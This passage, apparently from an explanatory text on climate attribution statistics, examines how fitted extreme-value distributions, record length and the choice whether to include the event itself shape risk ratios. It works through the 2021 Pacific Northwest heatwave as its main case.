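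The exact definition of the event also matters more when the tail is bounded. Buschow, Friederichs and Hense (2024), in *Reconciling risk-based and storyline attribution with Bayes theorem*, compare the usual definition, a value above the threshold, with a value exactly at the threshold. Under the shift model, the two definitions give the same ratio far out in an exponential or heavy tail, but different ratios in a bounded tail. In the example, the ratio for exactly 36 °C is about 620, one-fifth of the ratio for exceeding 36 °C.

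A ratio can also become very large when the distribution has no upper endpoint. The tail of a normal distribution thins ever faster, so under a fixed shift the ratio keeps growing as the threshold rises but stays finite. *Attributing extreme-event probability to a source variable* (2026), which examines the role of soil moisture in heatwaves of 2003 and 2010, reports ratios that rose with the threshold. A normal distribution shifted by the average warming reproduced all of them, so the rise was not evidence of any additional soil-moisture effect. The paper concludes that a ratio reported without its threshold is incomplete. Where the distribution is close to normal and the shift is nearly uniform, the shift and the spread together give the ratio at any threshold.

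Rain behaves differently because the scale model stretches the distribution instead of shifting it. Kiriliouk and Naveau (2019), in *Climate extreme event attribution using multivariate peaks-over-thresholds modeling and counterfactual theory*, worked out the limits using the generalised Pareto distribution, a close relative of the GEV that describes all values above a high threshold rather than yearly maxima. Its shape parameter, ξ, has the same meaning as in the GEV. If ξ is positive and the same in both climates, the fraction of attributable risk approaches a constant below 1, so the risk ratio stays finite. Under the scale model, the limiting ratio is the stretching factor raised to the power 1/ξ. If warming makes all rainfall amounts 14% larger and ξ is 0.2, a typical value for extreme rain, the ratio tends to 1.14^5, or about 1.9, so even an extraordinary downpour would have been possible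 without warming, but rarer.

These limits hold only if the shape is the same in both climates. Under Kiriliouk and Naveau's formula, the fraction of attributable risk approaches 1 far out in the tail if the factual shape is even slightly larger than the counterfactual shape, and 0 if it is slightly smaller. Two separate fits will almost never give exactly equal shapes, so sampling error in the shapes could determine the result for a sufficiently extreme event. The shift and scale models avoid this by holding the shape constant.

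### Confidence intervals for a fitted ratio

A fitted tail gives an estimated ratio even when neither ensemble contains the event, but the estimate still needs an interval. Jeon and colleagues compared three ways of calculating this interval for the central US heatwave of 2011. That summer's average daily maximum temperature was 2.47 °C above the 1961–1990 mean, which they estimated had a yearly probability of 0.032 at the time, or about 1 in 31.

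Summers in the climate model varied more than real ones. In the model, an anomaly of 2.47 °C had a probability of 66% in the factual climate and 13% in the counterfactual climate, so it was hardly extreme. The researchers therefore chose an anomaly that was as rare in the model as 2.47 °C was in reality. This was 4.84 °C, which the factual simulations exceeded with probability 0.032. They then calculated its probability in the counterfactual simulations. They call this method quantile bias correction.

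The data were 560 factual summers, from five runs covering 1901 to 2012, and 1,200 counterfactual summers from a pre-industrial simulation. The researchers fitted only the hottest fifth of each set. The counterfactual fit had a location of 1.415, a scale of 0.638 and a shape of −0.179, which puts its upper endpoint at about 4.98 °C. The event was only about 0.14 °C below that endpoint, where the ratio becomes infinite, so the estimate was as high as 2.1 million.

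The three methods gave very different 95% intervals:

| Method | Interval for the risk ratio |
|---|---|
| Delta method | about 110,000 to 39 million |
| Bootstrap, finite resamples only | about 4,700 to 700 billion |
| Likelihood-ratio test | 16.1 to infinity |

The delta method calculates a confidence interval for the ratio from the estimated errors in the fitted parameters, assuming that the logarithm of the ratio changes linearly with small changes in those parameters. Close to an endpoint, this assumption is badly wrong and the interval is far too narrow. When the estimated ratio is infinite, the method cannot produce an interval.

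The bootstrap fails for a related reason. Each resampled dataset gives a slightly different fit and therefore a slightly different endpoint. The ratio is infinite whenever the resampled event lies beyond the resampled counterfactual endpoint, as happened in nearly half of the resamples. Jeon and colleagues used the basic bootstrap, which sets the lower end of the interval as far below the estimate, on a logarithmic scale, as the 97.5th percentile of the resampled ratios lies above it. If more than 2.5% of the resampled ratios are infinite, that distance is infinite, and the lower bound on the ratio is zero.

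Jeon and colleagues' own method inverts a likelihood-ratio test, the procedure introduced earlier for counts. The likelihood measures how probable the observed data are under a given set of parameters. The steps are:

1. Fit both ensembles together without restriction, choosing the parameters that maximise their joint likelihood. There are seven: a baseline location, a warming trend, a scale and a shape for the factual climate, and a location, a scale and a shape for the counterfactual climate.
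2. Choose a trial ratio r. Since p1 is fixed at 0.032, p0 must equal 0.032/r.
3. Maximise the likelihood again under this constraint. The factual parameters determine z, the temperature that the factual climate exceeds with probability 0.032. The counterfactual location must then take the value that makes the probability of exceeding z equal to 0.032/r. The other six parameters remain free.
4. Calculate twice the difference between the two maximised log-likelihoods. If the result is below 3.841, the data are compatible with r.
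5. The lower confidence bound is the smallest r that passes.

In step 3, the formula for the counterfactual location comes from solving the GEV equation for μ:

μ = z + (σ/ξ) × {1 − [−ln(1 − 0.032/r)]^(−ξ)}

Here σ and ξ are the counterfactual scale and shape.

If r is the true ratio, the quantity in step 4 is below 3.841 about 95% of the time in large samples. Because 3.841 is the threshold for a two-sided test, a lower bound based on it is somewhat cautious, with a confidence level closer to 97.5%. Sherman and colleagues use the same test to check whether a record justifies including a trend with global temperature.

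This method works even when the estimated ratio is infinite because it does not use that estimate. It measures how much worse the fit becomes when the ratio is forced to be small. Near an endpoint, a modest change in the parameters can greatly reduce the ratio. For example, changing only the counterfactual shape parameter, from −0.18 to −0.10, lowers the ratio from 2.1 million to about 70. The test allows such changes as long as the model still fits the data reasonably well.

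Jeon and colleagues repeated the calculation for milder and more extreme events:

| Yearly probability in the factual climate (p1) | Estimated risk ratio | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | about 70 | 8.0 |
| 0.10 | about 530 | 11.7 |
| 0.05 | about 16,000 | 14.8 |
| 0.032 (2011 heatwave) | about 2.1 million | 16.1 |
| 0.023 | infinite | 16.8 |
| 0.010 | infinite | 16.9 |

The estimated risk ratio goes from 70 to infinity while the lower bound only doubles, so the researchers base their conclusion on the bound. They conclude that human influence made a summer like that of 2011 at least 16 times more likely. A small error in the event's rarity would barely alter that conclusion, although it could change the estimate from millions to infinity.

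In the Texas example, the Koopman lower bound, which is based on counts, collapsed at the highest threshold because hardly any runs were that hot. The fitted bound does not collapse because it uses the hottest fifth of all summers, however extreme the event is.

The result depends on the fitted curves and on the simulations behind them. Jeon and colleagues used a single climate model, and their counterfactual runs left out volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun's output. The observed record for the region shows so little warming that a fit with no trend scored slightly better on a standard criterion for comparing statistical models. The bias correction matters even more, because without it the estimated ratio would have been about 5 rather than 2.1 million. The correction assumes that the tail of the factual simulations behaves like the tail of the real climate, and the researchers concede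 that it is unclear how to check this with so few observations of such rare events.

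## How far a fitted tail can be trusted

Jeon and colleagues fitted their curves to part of 560 factual and 1,200 counterfactual summers. A weather station usually provides 50 to 150 yearly maxima, all from the one history that occurred, and researchers must estimate the location, scale, shape and warming trend from them.

### What a short record leaves open

Every yearly maximum helps place the curve on the temperature scale, because moving the curve by a degree or two would make it fit most of the values worse. The estimated shape of the upper tail depends much more on the few hottest years. A 60-year record has about six values in the top tenth of the distribution and, more often than not, none beyond the 1-in-100-year level.

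In the earlier example, the location is 30 °C, the scale is 1.7 °C and the shape is −0.2, so 36 °C has a return period of 455 years. With 60 maxima and no trend to estimate, the standard large-sample formulas give standard errors of about 0.24 °C for the location and 0.07 for the shape. With 150 maxima, they are 0.15 °C and 0.05. Underestimating the location by 0.24 °C lengthens the return period to about 750 years, while making the shape too negative by 0.07 lengthens it to about 82,000 years.

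The next table changes only the shape. The counterfactual climate is again 2 °C cooler.

| Shape | Upper endpoint today (°C) | Return period of 36 °C today | Risk ratio at 36 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 47.0 | 78 years | 7 |
| −0.15 | 41.3 | 153 years | 23 |
| −0.20 | 38.5 | 455 years | 3,100 |
| −0.25 | 36.8 | 5,200 years | infinite |
| −0.30 | 35.7 | infinite | undefined (0/0) |

With 60 years of data, the estimated shape would be off by 0.1 or more in roughly one fit in six. That is the difference between the table's middle row and its top or bottom row. Real fits vary a little less than the table implies, because an estimated shape that is too negative tends to come with a larger estimated scale, which partly offsets the error. Estimating a warming trend adds uncertainty.

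### Tests where the answer is known

The errors also tend to be in one direction. Zeder and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of a Short Observational Record*, found that fits to short records generally underestimate the temperature of rare heatwaves and overestimate their return periods.

Nobody knows the true return period of a real heatwave, so they used large ensembles of climate simulations. Zeder, Sippel and Fischer (2023), in *A systematic evaluation of return period estimates from short observational records*, set out the procedure:

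1. Pool all the runs of an ensemble (84 from one climate model, 90 from another) and fit a GEV distribution with a warming trend. With so much data, this gives a reliable value for the 100-year temperature.
2. Take 71 years from a single run, as if it were the only history available, and fit the same kind of distribution.
3. Compare the single-run estimate of the 100-year temperature with the pooled one, and see what return period the single-run fit gives for the pooled value.

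Some of the simulations contained heatwaves comparable to the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave. Zeder, Sippel and Fischer report in *Are return period estimates from observational records reliable for low-likelihood heatwave events* (2023) that a distribution fitted to the data before such an event would have given it a probability of zero. The event was certainly possible, since the model produced it.

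The researchers also fitted artificial data drawn from GEV distributions with known parameters, so any bias could not come from choosing the wrong distribution. The fits still tended to make the shape parameter too negative, and this bias disappeared only as the samples grew. The bias has also worsened in recent decades as the warming signal has emerged, so it is largest for the heatwaves that attribution studies now examine.

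This bias lengthens return periods and, other things being equal, also tends to exaggerate the risk ratio for heat when records are short. A shape parameter that is too negative lowers the endpoint in both climates, but a given event lies closer to the counterfactual endpoint, so p0 shrinks by a larger factor than p1.

The fitting method accounts for part of the problem. Maximum likelihood, the usual method, picks the single set of parameters that makes the data most probable, then calculates the return period as if those parameters were certain. A Bayesian analysis can instead average over the plausible parameters. Suppose shapes of −0.1 and −0.3 are equally plausible. In the table, the first gives 36 °C a yearly probability of 1 in 78 and the second gives it zero, so the average is 1 in 156, about three times the probability for a shape of −0.2. Uncertainty about the shape raises the estimate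 here because a probability can rise a long way but cannot fall below zero. Zeder and colleagues found that Bayesian fitting reduced the bias without removing it.

They also criticise the Wald interval, a common confidence interval that extends equally far above and below the estimate. Uncertainty about a tail is rarely symmetric, so a symmetric interval could badly understate the risk. In the table, changing the shape by 0.1 in one direction raises the endpoint by 8.5 °C, while the same change in the other direction lowers it by only 2.8 °C. *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* (2020) gives a rainfall example based on 142 heavy falls. The best estimate of the risk measure was 148 mm, and the likelihood-based 95% interval ran from 109 to 247 mm, or from 39 mm below the estimate to 99 mm above it.

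Zeder and colleagues advise against using Wald intervals to check climate models in attribution studies. These checks compare the parameters fitted to a model's output with those fitted to observations, and misleading intervals could lead researchers to discard a good model or keep a bad one. Unlike Wald intervals, intervals based on the likelihood-ratio test, such as those of Jeon and colleagues, do not have to be symmetric.

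### Whether to include the event itself

Researchers usually begin an attribution study because an extreme event has just happened. Leaving that event out of the fit discards the most informative value in the record, but if they include it, they are fitting a record chosen because it ends with an extreme. Zeder and colleagues found that the estimates are biased even when the event is included.

Whether the event is included in the fit can change the conclusion. For the 2021 heatwave, this choice helps determine whether the fitted probability is zero or close to zero, according to *Storylines for unprecedented heatwaves based on ensemble boosting*. Sherman and colleagues found a similar sensitivity in the record from Verkhoyansk, Siberia, where the temperature reached 38 °C in June 2020. They resampled the record 5,000 times and estimated the warming trend each time. The estimates formed two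 clusters, presumably because some resamples contained 2020 and others did not. The trend was clearly different from zero only when the event was included.

A third possibility is to leave out the record event but keep the years after it. *The most at-risk regions in the world for high-impact heatwaves* does this in a global survey of temperatures from 1959 to 2021, comparing each region's record with the fitted 1-in-10,000-year value. If the record lies beyond the fitted endpoint, the method cannot give it a return period.

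### How long a record must be

Patel and Schneider (2025), in *When Climate Datasets Are Too Short*, measured how the bias depends on record length. They simulated an idealised planet covered entirely by ocean, with a steady climate. Without continents, all places at the same distance from the equator have the same climate, so the researchers could join 248 years of weather from each of 52 well-separated places into one series of 12,896 years. They fitted a GEV distribution to the whole series, then cut the series into segments of 10, 30, 50 or 100 years and fitted each one.

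For daily rainfall at about 40° latitude, the 10-year segments typically gave values that were too low for every return period longer than about ten years. Their estimates also varied widely. The middle half of their 1,000-year rainfall estimates spanned 28.6 mm, compared with 12.8 mm for 30-year segments and 6.8 mm for 100-year segments.

Errors in the shape caused most of the errors in the rare values. Where the true shape was negative, short segments made it look even more negative. Patel and Schneider explain that a short record is unlikely to contain values near the upper limit, so the limit appears lower than it is. Temperature needed longer records than rainfall, and even 30-year segments often gave a shape that was much too negative.

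In the few places where rainfall had a positive shape, the bias was slightly in the opposite direction, which would tend to make risk ratios for rain too small. Under the scale model, a 14% increase in rainfall gives a limiting ratio of about 1.9 if the shape is 0.2, but only 1.5 if the shape is estimated as 0.3.

Patel and Schneider conclude that unbiased estimates generally need segments of at least 30 to 50 years, depending on the variable and the latitude. They repeated the test with a 500-year simulation of the pre-industrial climate that included continents and a full ocean. Estimates of the 100-year temperature from short segments were up to 1.5 °C too low, with the largest errors in the middle latitudes.

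Averaging separate fits to many short segments cancels random errors, but not an error that nearly all the fits share. Splitting 300 years into thirty 10-year segments therefore gives a stable but wrong answer. Patel and Schneider find that once there are 20 to 30 segments, extra simulation time is better used to lengthen the segments than to add more. If all the runs share the same climate, researchers can also pool the yearly maxima and fit them once. Both Patel and Schneider's study and that of Zeder and colleagues obtained their reference values this way.

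At the 30-to-50-year minimum, the typical estimate across many records is about right. An estimate of rare rainfall values from a single weather station's record of 30 or even 50 years could still be around 20% too high or too low. The simulated climates were also steady, so the fits did not have to estimate a trend.

### When an event covers several places

Flooding often depends on heavy rain at several places at once. The researcher must then model how often neighbouring places are extreme together, as well as how extreme each can be. Li and Castro-Camilo tested three ways of doing this:

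- The multivariate generalised Pareto distribution assumes that the link between places stays equally strong however extreme the rain becomes.
- The exponential factor copula model allows the link to weaken as the rain becomes more extreme.
- The Huser–Wadsworth model also allows this, and lets the data determine whether the link eventually disappears.

One test used artificial data for two places, generated from the Huser–Wadsworth model with 1,000 observations in each dataset. For an event with a true probability of 1%, the typical error was 0.21 to 0.25 percentage points with the Pareto model, but at most 0.05 with the factor copula. In a separate test, misjudging the dependence between the places harmed the estimates much more than using the wrong distribution for each place.

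Next they applied all three models to rainfall simulated with and without human influence. One climate model supplied winter rainfall at 433 locations in Europe from 1985 to 2014, and another supplied year-round rainfall at 251 locations in the United States from 1981 to 2014. They considered events with return periods of 5 and 50 years in the counterfactual climate.

For Europe, the models' estimates differed even in the direction of the effect. The Pareto estimates suggested that human influence had mostly made extreme rain less likely, while the factor copula estimates suggested the opposite. Most of the Huser–Wadsworth estimates were close to no change. For the United States, the Pareto model again gave widespread decreases. The Huser–Wadsworth model gave strong signals in both directions, and many of the factor copula's estimates were near zero or uncertain.

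These disagreements arose for events far more common than a 1-in-1,000-year heatwave. At the sites the researchers checked, the Pareto model overstated how often neighbouring places had extreme rain together, and the other two models came closer. The Huser–Wadsworth model did worse at individual locations and clearly underestimated rainfall in the United States, so Li and Castro-Camilo trust the factor copula most. They did not test the models on heat, where the disagreements could be larger or smaller.

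### Whether the trend reflects human influence

Even with a long record and a well-chosen distribution, the estimate of the trend, α, can be wrong. This trend determines how far apart the factual and counterfactual curves lie. The error can be large, as in the pre-industrial simulation where Sherman and colleagues found a trend without human influence. They divided its 1,800 years into 18 segments, each about as long as the observed record, and fitted each one. For summer heat in south-eastern Australia, the median α was 4.9 °C per degree of global warming.

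If El Niño makes Australian heatwaves 1 °C hotter and the global mean 0.2 °C warmer, a fit that uses only global temperature gives a slope of 5 °C per degree of global warming. World Weather Attribution averages global temperature over four years to reduce this effect, but this may not remove it completely, and some natural cycles last longer than four years.

The problem should be smaller in today's climate, because El Niño accounts for much less of the variation in global temperature once emissions have warmed the globe by a degree or more. In 35 simulations that included human emissions, the median α for Australia was 0.4. The estimate from Australian observations was about 2, near the top of the simulated range, and Sherman and colleagues suspect that natural variability inflated it. If α is too high, the fitted counterfactual climate is too cool and p0 is too low. Near an endpoint, half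 a degree of excess cooling can inflate the risk ratio enormously.

The objection is more serious in some places than in others. A likelihood-ratio test supported including a trend in 33 of the 35 simulations for Siberian heat, but in only 5 of the 35 for Australian heat. For a drought in Madagascar, the observed record had just 14 values for fitting four parameters, which Sherman and colleagues consider too few for any meaningful attribution.

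They propose adding a measure of El Niño to the fit and testing the method on simulations without emissions. They acknowledge that World Weather Attribution's use of climate models, usually several, is already a safeguard, and say their results are not evidence against a link between global warming and local extremes. But climate models have errors too. In the simulations with emissions, Arctic summers warmed by 1.8 °C for each degree of global warming, compared with 1.3 °C in observations.

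### Whether heat has an upper limit

Sherman and colleagues also found that a normal distribution fitted the Siberian and Australian records about as well as a GEV distribution, although the two can give very different probabilities for the rarest events.

In *It Is Normal*, Krakauer (2024) compared the two distributions by how well they forecast. He used 310 weather stations with 31 to 158 years of data. For each station, he fitted both distributions to the first 30 years, each with a trend in global temperature, and forecast the hottest day of the 31st year. He then added that year to the data and forecast the next, and so on, which gave 11,677 station forecasts. He did the same with a global reconstruction of past weather, for 100 individual locations and 231 large regions.

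Each forecast's score was the logarithm of the probability density it gave to the temperature that occurred. This score penalises a forecaster heavily for treating a real event as nearly impossible, and infinitely for treating it as impossible. The normal distribution had the better average score in all three datasets.

Its advantage came from the most extreme years:

| Station maxima above the forecast's | Expected if forecasts were accurate | GEV | Normal |
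|---|---|---|---|
| 99th percentile | about 117 | 183 | 191 |
| 99.9th percentile | about 12 | 47 | 29 |

The GEV and normal forecasts were about equally wrong at the 99th percentile. At the 99.9th, the GEV forecasts were exceeded about four times as often as they should have been, and the normal forecasts about two and a half times as often. Krakauer had already averaged the GEV forecasts over many plausible parameter values, so the weaknesses of maximum likelihood do not explain why they did worse.

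Krakauer offers several explanations. The normal distribution has one fewer parameter than the GEV distribution, which helps when records are short. In places with strong seasons, the yearly maximum is the largest of only a few dozen hot days, perhaps too few for extreme value theory to apply. The preprint, *It's Normal* (2024), also argues that a hard limit just above the old record is physically implausible, because an unusual but possible weather pattern can generally push temperatures well past that record. He recommends that World Weather Attribution replace the GEV distribution for heat, or at least supplement it.

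Philip and colleagues, by contrast, write in their protocol that normal distributions often describe tails poorly. Krakauer's results do not fully settle the question, because his normal forecasts also underestimated the worst heat, and 29 exceedances in more than 11,000 forecasts provide little evidence about a 1-in-1,000-year event at any one place. The normal distribution performed well partly because he allowed for uncertainty in its mean and spread, so the forecast followed a t distribution, which has a heavier tail than a normal one.

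The choice of distribution strongly affects the risk ratio. A normal distribution with the same mean and spread as the GEV distribution in the earlier example gives 36 °C a return period of about 670 years today, not very different from the GEV's 455. But under the same 2 °C shift, its risk ratio is about 70 instead of 3,100. At 37 °C, the ratio is about 120 with the normal distribution and infinite with the GEV.

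Krakauer (2024), in *Extending the blended generalized extreme value distribution*, also avoids a hard limit by modifying the GEV distribution so that a negative shape no longer produces an upper endpoint. This version forecast extreme heat better than the original. *When record breaking heat waves should not surprise* reports a heavy tail for temperatures in Portland, Oregon, and a return period of 300 to 1,000 years for the city's 46.7 °C in 2021, which was impossible under other fits.

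## The 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave and its three fits

Portland's 46.7 °C was one of many records set in late June 2021, when a strong high-pressure system stalled over the Pacific coast of the United States and Canada. Between 27 and 29 June, temperatures in Oregon, Washington and British Columbia rose far above 40 °C, in places 16 to 20 °C above normal for the date. A wildfire largely destroyed the village of Lytton soon after it set a Canadian record of 49.6 °C. Only about half the region's homes had air conditioning. Philip and colleagues cite estimates of 619 heat-related deaths in British Columbia, 196 in Washington and 100 in Oregon.

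Within weeks of the heatwave, World Weather Attribution published its result in *Western North American extreme heat virtually impossible without human-caused climate change* (2021). Philip and colleagues published the full analysis the following year. The standard method had failed at the first step, and their paper describes what they tried instead.

The event was defined by the highest daily maximum temperature of the year, averaged over a box that contains Portland, Seattle and Vancouver. The data since 1950 came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. The value for 2021 was 39.7 °C, which was 5.7 °C above the 34.0 °C record from the previous 71 years.

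The researchers fitted a GEV distribution under the shift model and compared the 2021 climate with one 1.2 °C cooler, representing the late nineteenth century. They then had to decide how to treat the 2021 value.

### Leaving the heatwave out

They usually left the event out of the fit, so that choosing a record for its extreme ending would not distort the tail. A GEV distribution fitted the yearly maximum temperatures up to 2020 very well, with the maximum warming about twice as fast as the globe. But the shape parameter was about −0.4, which put the upper endpoint at 35.5 ± 1.3 °C. The heatwave was 4.2 °C above that endpoint, more than three times the margin of error.

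This fit gives 39.7 °C zero probability even in the climate of 2021, so its risk ratio is undefined (0/0) rather than infinite. Philip and colleagues concluded that the fit was not a valid description of heatwaves in the area.

No physical theory supported the figure of 35.5 °C either. In *Attributing and projecting heatwaves is hard*, van Oldenborgh, Wehner and colleagues (2022) wrote that they knew of no rigorous derivation of an upper endpoint for extreme heat. They suspected that evaporation and convection carry heat away faster as the surface warms.

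### Requiring the heatwave to be possible

Next, Philip and colleagues kept the 2021 value out of the data but rejected every set of parameters with an endpoint below 39.7 °C, because the heatwave had happened. They took the best fit among the rest.

This constraint mainly affects the shape parameter. With a scale of 1.7 °C, close to what the researchers estimated, the endpoint lies 4.25 °C above the location for a shape of −0.4 and 8.5 °C above it for a shape of −0.2. The constrained fit had a shape of about −0.2 and a somewhat larger warming trend. It matched the data up to 2020 noticeably less well and still gave the heatwave a return period of at least 10,000 years in today's climate.

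The long return period is partly a result of the method. The earlier years favour a low endpoint, so the best fit that satisfies the constraint probably has an endpoint just above 39.7 °C, which makes the estimated probability of reaching that temperature barely above zero.

### Including the heatwave

The remaining fit used all 72 years, including 2021, and gave a return period of about 1,000 years, with a 95% lower bound of 100 years. The risk ratio was 390, with an interval from 3.2 to infinity. An equally rare heatwave in the late nineteenth century would have been 3.1 °C cooler (1.2 to 4.8 °C).

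Philip and colleagues used this fit for the rest of their analysis because it draws on all the available information. The usual objection to including the event is that if researchers draw a region around the most extreme heat, that year's value is not comparable with the others and does not belong in the same fit. The team argued that this applied only in part, because they chose the general area because of the heat but chose the box within it for its population and terrain.

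They conceded, though, that none of the three fits was fully satisfactory and that, with so few data, it was difficult to judge whether the method was appropriate at all. Including 2021 also assumes that the heatwave came from the same distribution as earlier heat, which the fit without 2021 had put in doubt.

Miralles and Davison (2023), in *Timing and spatial selection bias in rapid extreme event attribution*, studied this choice with simulated data. If a fit ignores the fact that the extreme itself prompted the study, including the final value tends to make the event look too common, and leaving it out tends to make it look too rare. Their remedy is to name a threshold η that would have triggered a study, and to build it into the likelihood:

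likelihood = [f(x₁)/F(η)] × … × [f(x_{T−1})/F(η)] × [f(x_T)/(1 − F(η))]

Here f is the GEV density, F(η) is the probability that a year's value stays below the threshold η, and x_T is the value that triggered the study. The fit treats each earlier value as one that had to be below η, and the last as one that had to be above it. In the simulations, this reduced the bias in the estimated 200-year value. Miralles and Davison say it also removes the need for constraints like the one in the second fit.

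It might not have solved the problem in 2021. They advise dropping the last term when estimating the return period of the triggering event itself, and without that term the formula allows an endpoint below the event. The estimated return periods also varied enormously between simulated datasets. In practice, researchers must usually guess the threshold after the event.

### Infinite ratios in three cities

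Philip and colleagues also fitted the long records of three weather stations, with 2021 included:

| Station | Record begins | Old record (°C) | 2021 (°C) | Return period today | Risk ratio | Increase in intensity (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portland airport | 1938 | 41.7 | 46.7 | 700 years (at least 70) | infinite (at least 6) | 3.4 (0.3 to 5.3) |
| Seattle–Tacoma airport | 1948 | 39.4 | 42.2 | 300 years (at least 40) | infinite (at least 7) | 3.8 (0.7 to 5.7) |
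| New Westminster, near Vancouver | 1875 | 37.6 | 41.4 | 1,000 years (at least 70) | infinite (at least 170) | 3.4 (1.9 to 5.5) |

Seattle's heat was the least rare of the three but has an infinite risk ratio, while the regional average, with a return period of 1,000 years, has a ratio of 390. Whether the ratio is infinite depends on whether the observed temperature falls just above or just below the fitted counterfactual endpoint, so an infinite ratio does not mean that the heat was the most exceptional.

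The lower bound on the increase is 1.9 °C for New Westminster, much higher than for the other two (it is 0.3 °C for Portland), probably because a record that begins in 1875 gives a better estimate of the warming. However, the New Westminster record has gaps and combines three sites.

All these intervals come from the bootstrap, in which about 37% of the resampled datasets leave out 2021. Fits to those datasets will often resemble the fit without 2021, in which the heatwave has zero probability in both climates.

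### From the record to "at least 150 times"

Philip and colleagues then used 21 climate models, with 224 runs in total, that passed checks on their seasonal cycle, their spatial pattern, and the scale and shape of their fitted GEV distributions. For each model, they took the temperature that it reaches once in 1,000 years in the present climate, rather than 39.7 °C, and estimated how much rarer that temperature would have been without warming. These temperatures ranged from 30 to 43 °C.

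Nine of the 21 models gave an infinite ratio, and the rest gave ratios from about 2 to 150,000. The estimated changes in intensity were much closer together, from 0.2 to 2.6 °C.

To combine the models with the observations, the researchers replaced each infinite ratio with 10,000. They reported only a lower limit, that a heatwave with a current return period of 1,000 years would have been at least 150 times rarer without human-caused warming. World Weather Attribution says it gives no best estimate in such cases because the best estimate and the upper bound are very poorly defined for extreme heat. The combined estimate was that warming had made the heatwave about 2 °C hotter (1.2 to 2.8 °C). With 2 °C of total global warming, 0.8 °C more than by 2021, such a heatwave would return roughly every 5 to 10 years.

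### Bad luck or a different kind of heatwave

All these numbers are based on the assumption that the heatwave was a very unlikely draw from the same distribution as earlier heat, or, as Philip and colleagues put it, "really bad luck". The alternative is that several processes amplified one another in a way they had not done there before. For example, dry soil cools the air less because less water evaporates from it. In that case the heatwave would belong to a different population with its own, possibly unknown, statistics, and we could learn little about it from a fit to ordinary yearly maxima. If warming had made such a combination more likely, the shift model could also understate the human influence.

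They found no clear sign of a different population, but did not rule it out. The high pressure was a record, though not far out of line with its long-term trend. About 1% of earlier June and July weather patterns closely resembled that of 28 June. The preceding months had been dry, but not extremely so. Weather forecasting systems could also simulate the heatwave's detailed physics, according to *Heatwave attribution based on reliable operational weather forecasts*, so it did not depend on processes unknown to forecasters.

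Philip and colleagues also estimated how often a heatwave this rare should occur somewhere in the world. The heat covered about 1.5% of the world's land, which could be divided into about 60 areas of that size. If each area independently has such a heatwave once every 1,000 years on average, one should occur somewhere about every 17 years (1,000/60), which they give as roughly 15. Using the lower bound of 100 years for the return period shortens the interval to about a year and a half.

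This makes chance look like a reasonable explanation, but the argument is partly circular, because the 1,000-year figure comes from the fit that assumed the heatwave came from the same distribution as the earlier years. With the constrained fit's figure of 10,000 years or more, the same calculation gives at least 170 years, and the heatwave looks surprising even on a worldwide scale.

### Whether 2021 belongs with the earlier years

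Bercos-Hickey, O'Brien and Wehner tested this assumption in *Anthropogenic Contributions to the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave* (2022). Wehner also co-authored the paper by Philip and colleagues. The new study fitted GEV distributions to data from individual US weather stations instead of a regional average, and let the location parameter depend on greenhouse gas levels. When the fits used data up to 2020, most of the heatwave's peak temperatures fell outside the fitted range.

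The researchers then used a chi-square test to check how well each distribution fit its own data. Without 2021, the p-values were generally above 0.2, so the test detected no misfit. With 2021 included, they fell below 0.05, because a distribution with a tail long enough to reach the heatwave no longer fit the other years well.

Bercos-Hickey and colleagues concluded that the 2021 temperatures came from a different distribution, and that neither kind of fit can support a statement about greenhouse gases. In their view, the statistics show only that such temperatures were virtually impossible under any weather previously seen in the region, with or without warming.

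Their test is good evidence that the fit including 2021 is poor, but weaker evidence that 2021 came from a different population. A p-value below 0.05 would be surprising in a record picked at random, but researchers picked this one because it ended with an outlier. A good fit to the 71 earlier years also doesn't show that the fitted endpoint is right.

McKinnon and Simpson (2022), in *How Unexpected Was the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave?*, show that chance alone can produce the same pattern. They used 50 runs of one climate model, totalling 8,550 simulated years up to 2020. From these they selected 351 locations where early-summer temperatures varied similarly to those in the Pacific Northwest and the hottest value was at least four standard deviations above average. At each location they fitted a GEV distribution to 71 years excluding the extreme, usually the years just before it.

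The fits passed a standard test at 350 of the 351 locations. Yet at 64% of them the fitted distribution gave the extreme a probability of zero, although its true probability was around 1 in 8,550 per year. So if a later heatwave is "impossible" under a distribution that fit well, that does not prove the heatwave was of a new kind.

### Return periods near 100,000 years

McKinnon and Simpson also estimated how rare the 2021 heat was. They removed the warming trend from the records of 69 weather stations and measured each station's 2021 peak in standard deviations above the average for 15 June to 15 July. Summer temperatures in this region are skewed towards heat, with mostly mild weather and occasional very hot days. The more skewed a station's earlier temperatures were, the larger its 2021 peak tended to be (correlation 0.76). A normal distribution would miss this skew and underestimate the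 chance of extreme heat.

For each station, they found places in the climate model with similar skewness and kurtosis, which describes how much of a distribution lies in its tails. They searched all land between 40°N and 70°N and recorded the hottest value at each matching place in 8,550 years. For stations where the 2021 peak exceeded 4.5 standard deviations, an average of only 6% of these maxima were higher than the observed peak. The probability is therefore about

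0.06 × 1/8,550 = 1 in 142,500

which they round to 1 in 100,000 per year. UCLA's *Are extreme heat waves happening more than expected?*, a summary of the study, gives about 1 in 10,000 for comparable heatwaves in general and 1 in 100,000 for the cities with the most extreme temperatures.

These figures do not directly contradict the 1,000 years from the GEV fit, because they describe a single place during one month, while the 1,000 years applies to a regional average on the hottest day of the year. A given temperature is also more unusual in late June than in late July, normally the region's hottest time. And because McKinnon and Simpson removed the warming trend, they calculated the rarity of the weather, not a risk ratio.

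They too consider bad luck the most likely explanation. They count about 156,000 separate weather events worldwide in the past century, and people study the most extreme ones. Their rough calculation treats the globe as about 30 independent regions, which gives 3,000 early summers in a century, so a 1-in-100,000 event would occur in about 3% of centuries. If other months are equally prone to such extremes, the figure rises to about 30%, and it rises further because each region contains many places where an extreme could occur. These figures make bad luck a strained but not absurd explanation.

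Before 2021, the region's hottest days had not been warming significantly faster than its average days, which is evidence against the tail already changing. But the climate model projects that the most extreme heat will become more frequent than average warming alone would imply. McKinnon and Simpson would revisit their estimate if similar events became more common. Lucarini (2023) used long climate simulations and a different branch of probability theory, and also found that the heatwave was an unlikely but possible result of natural variability and that climate change had made it much more probable.

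### What "virtually impossible" rested on

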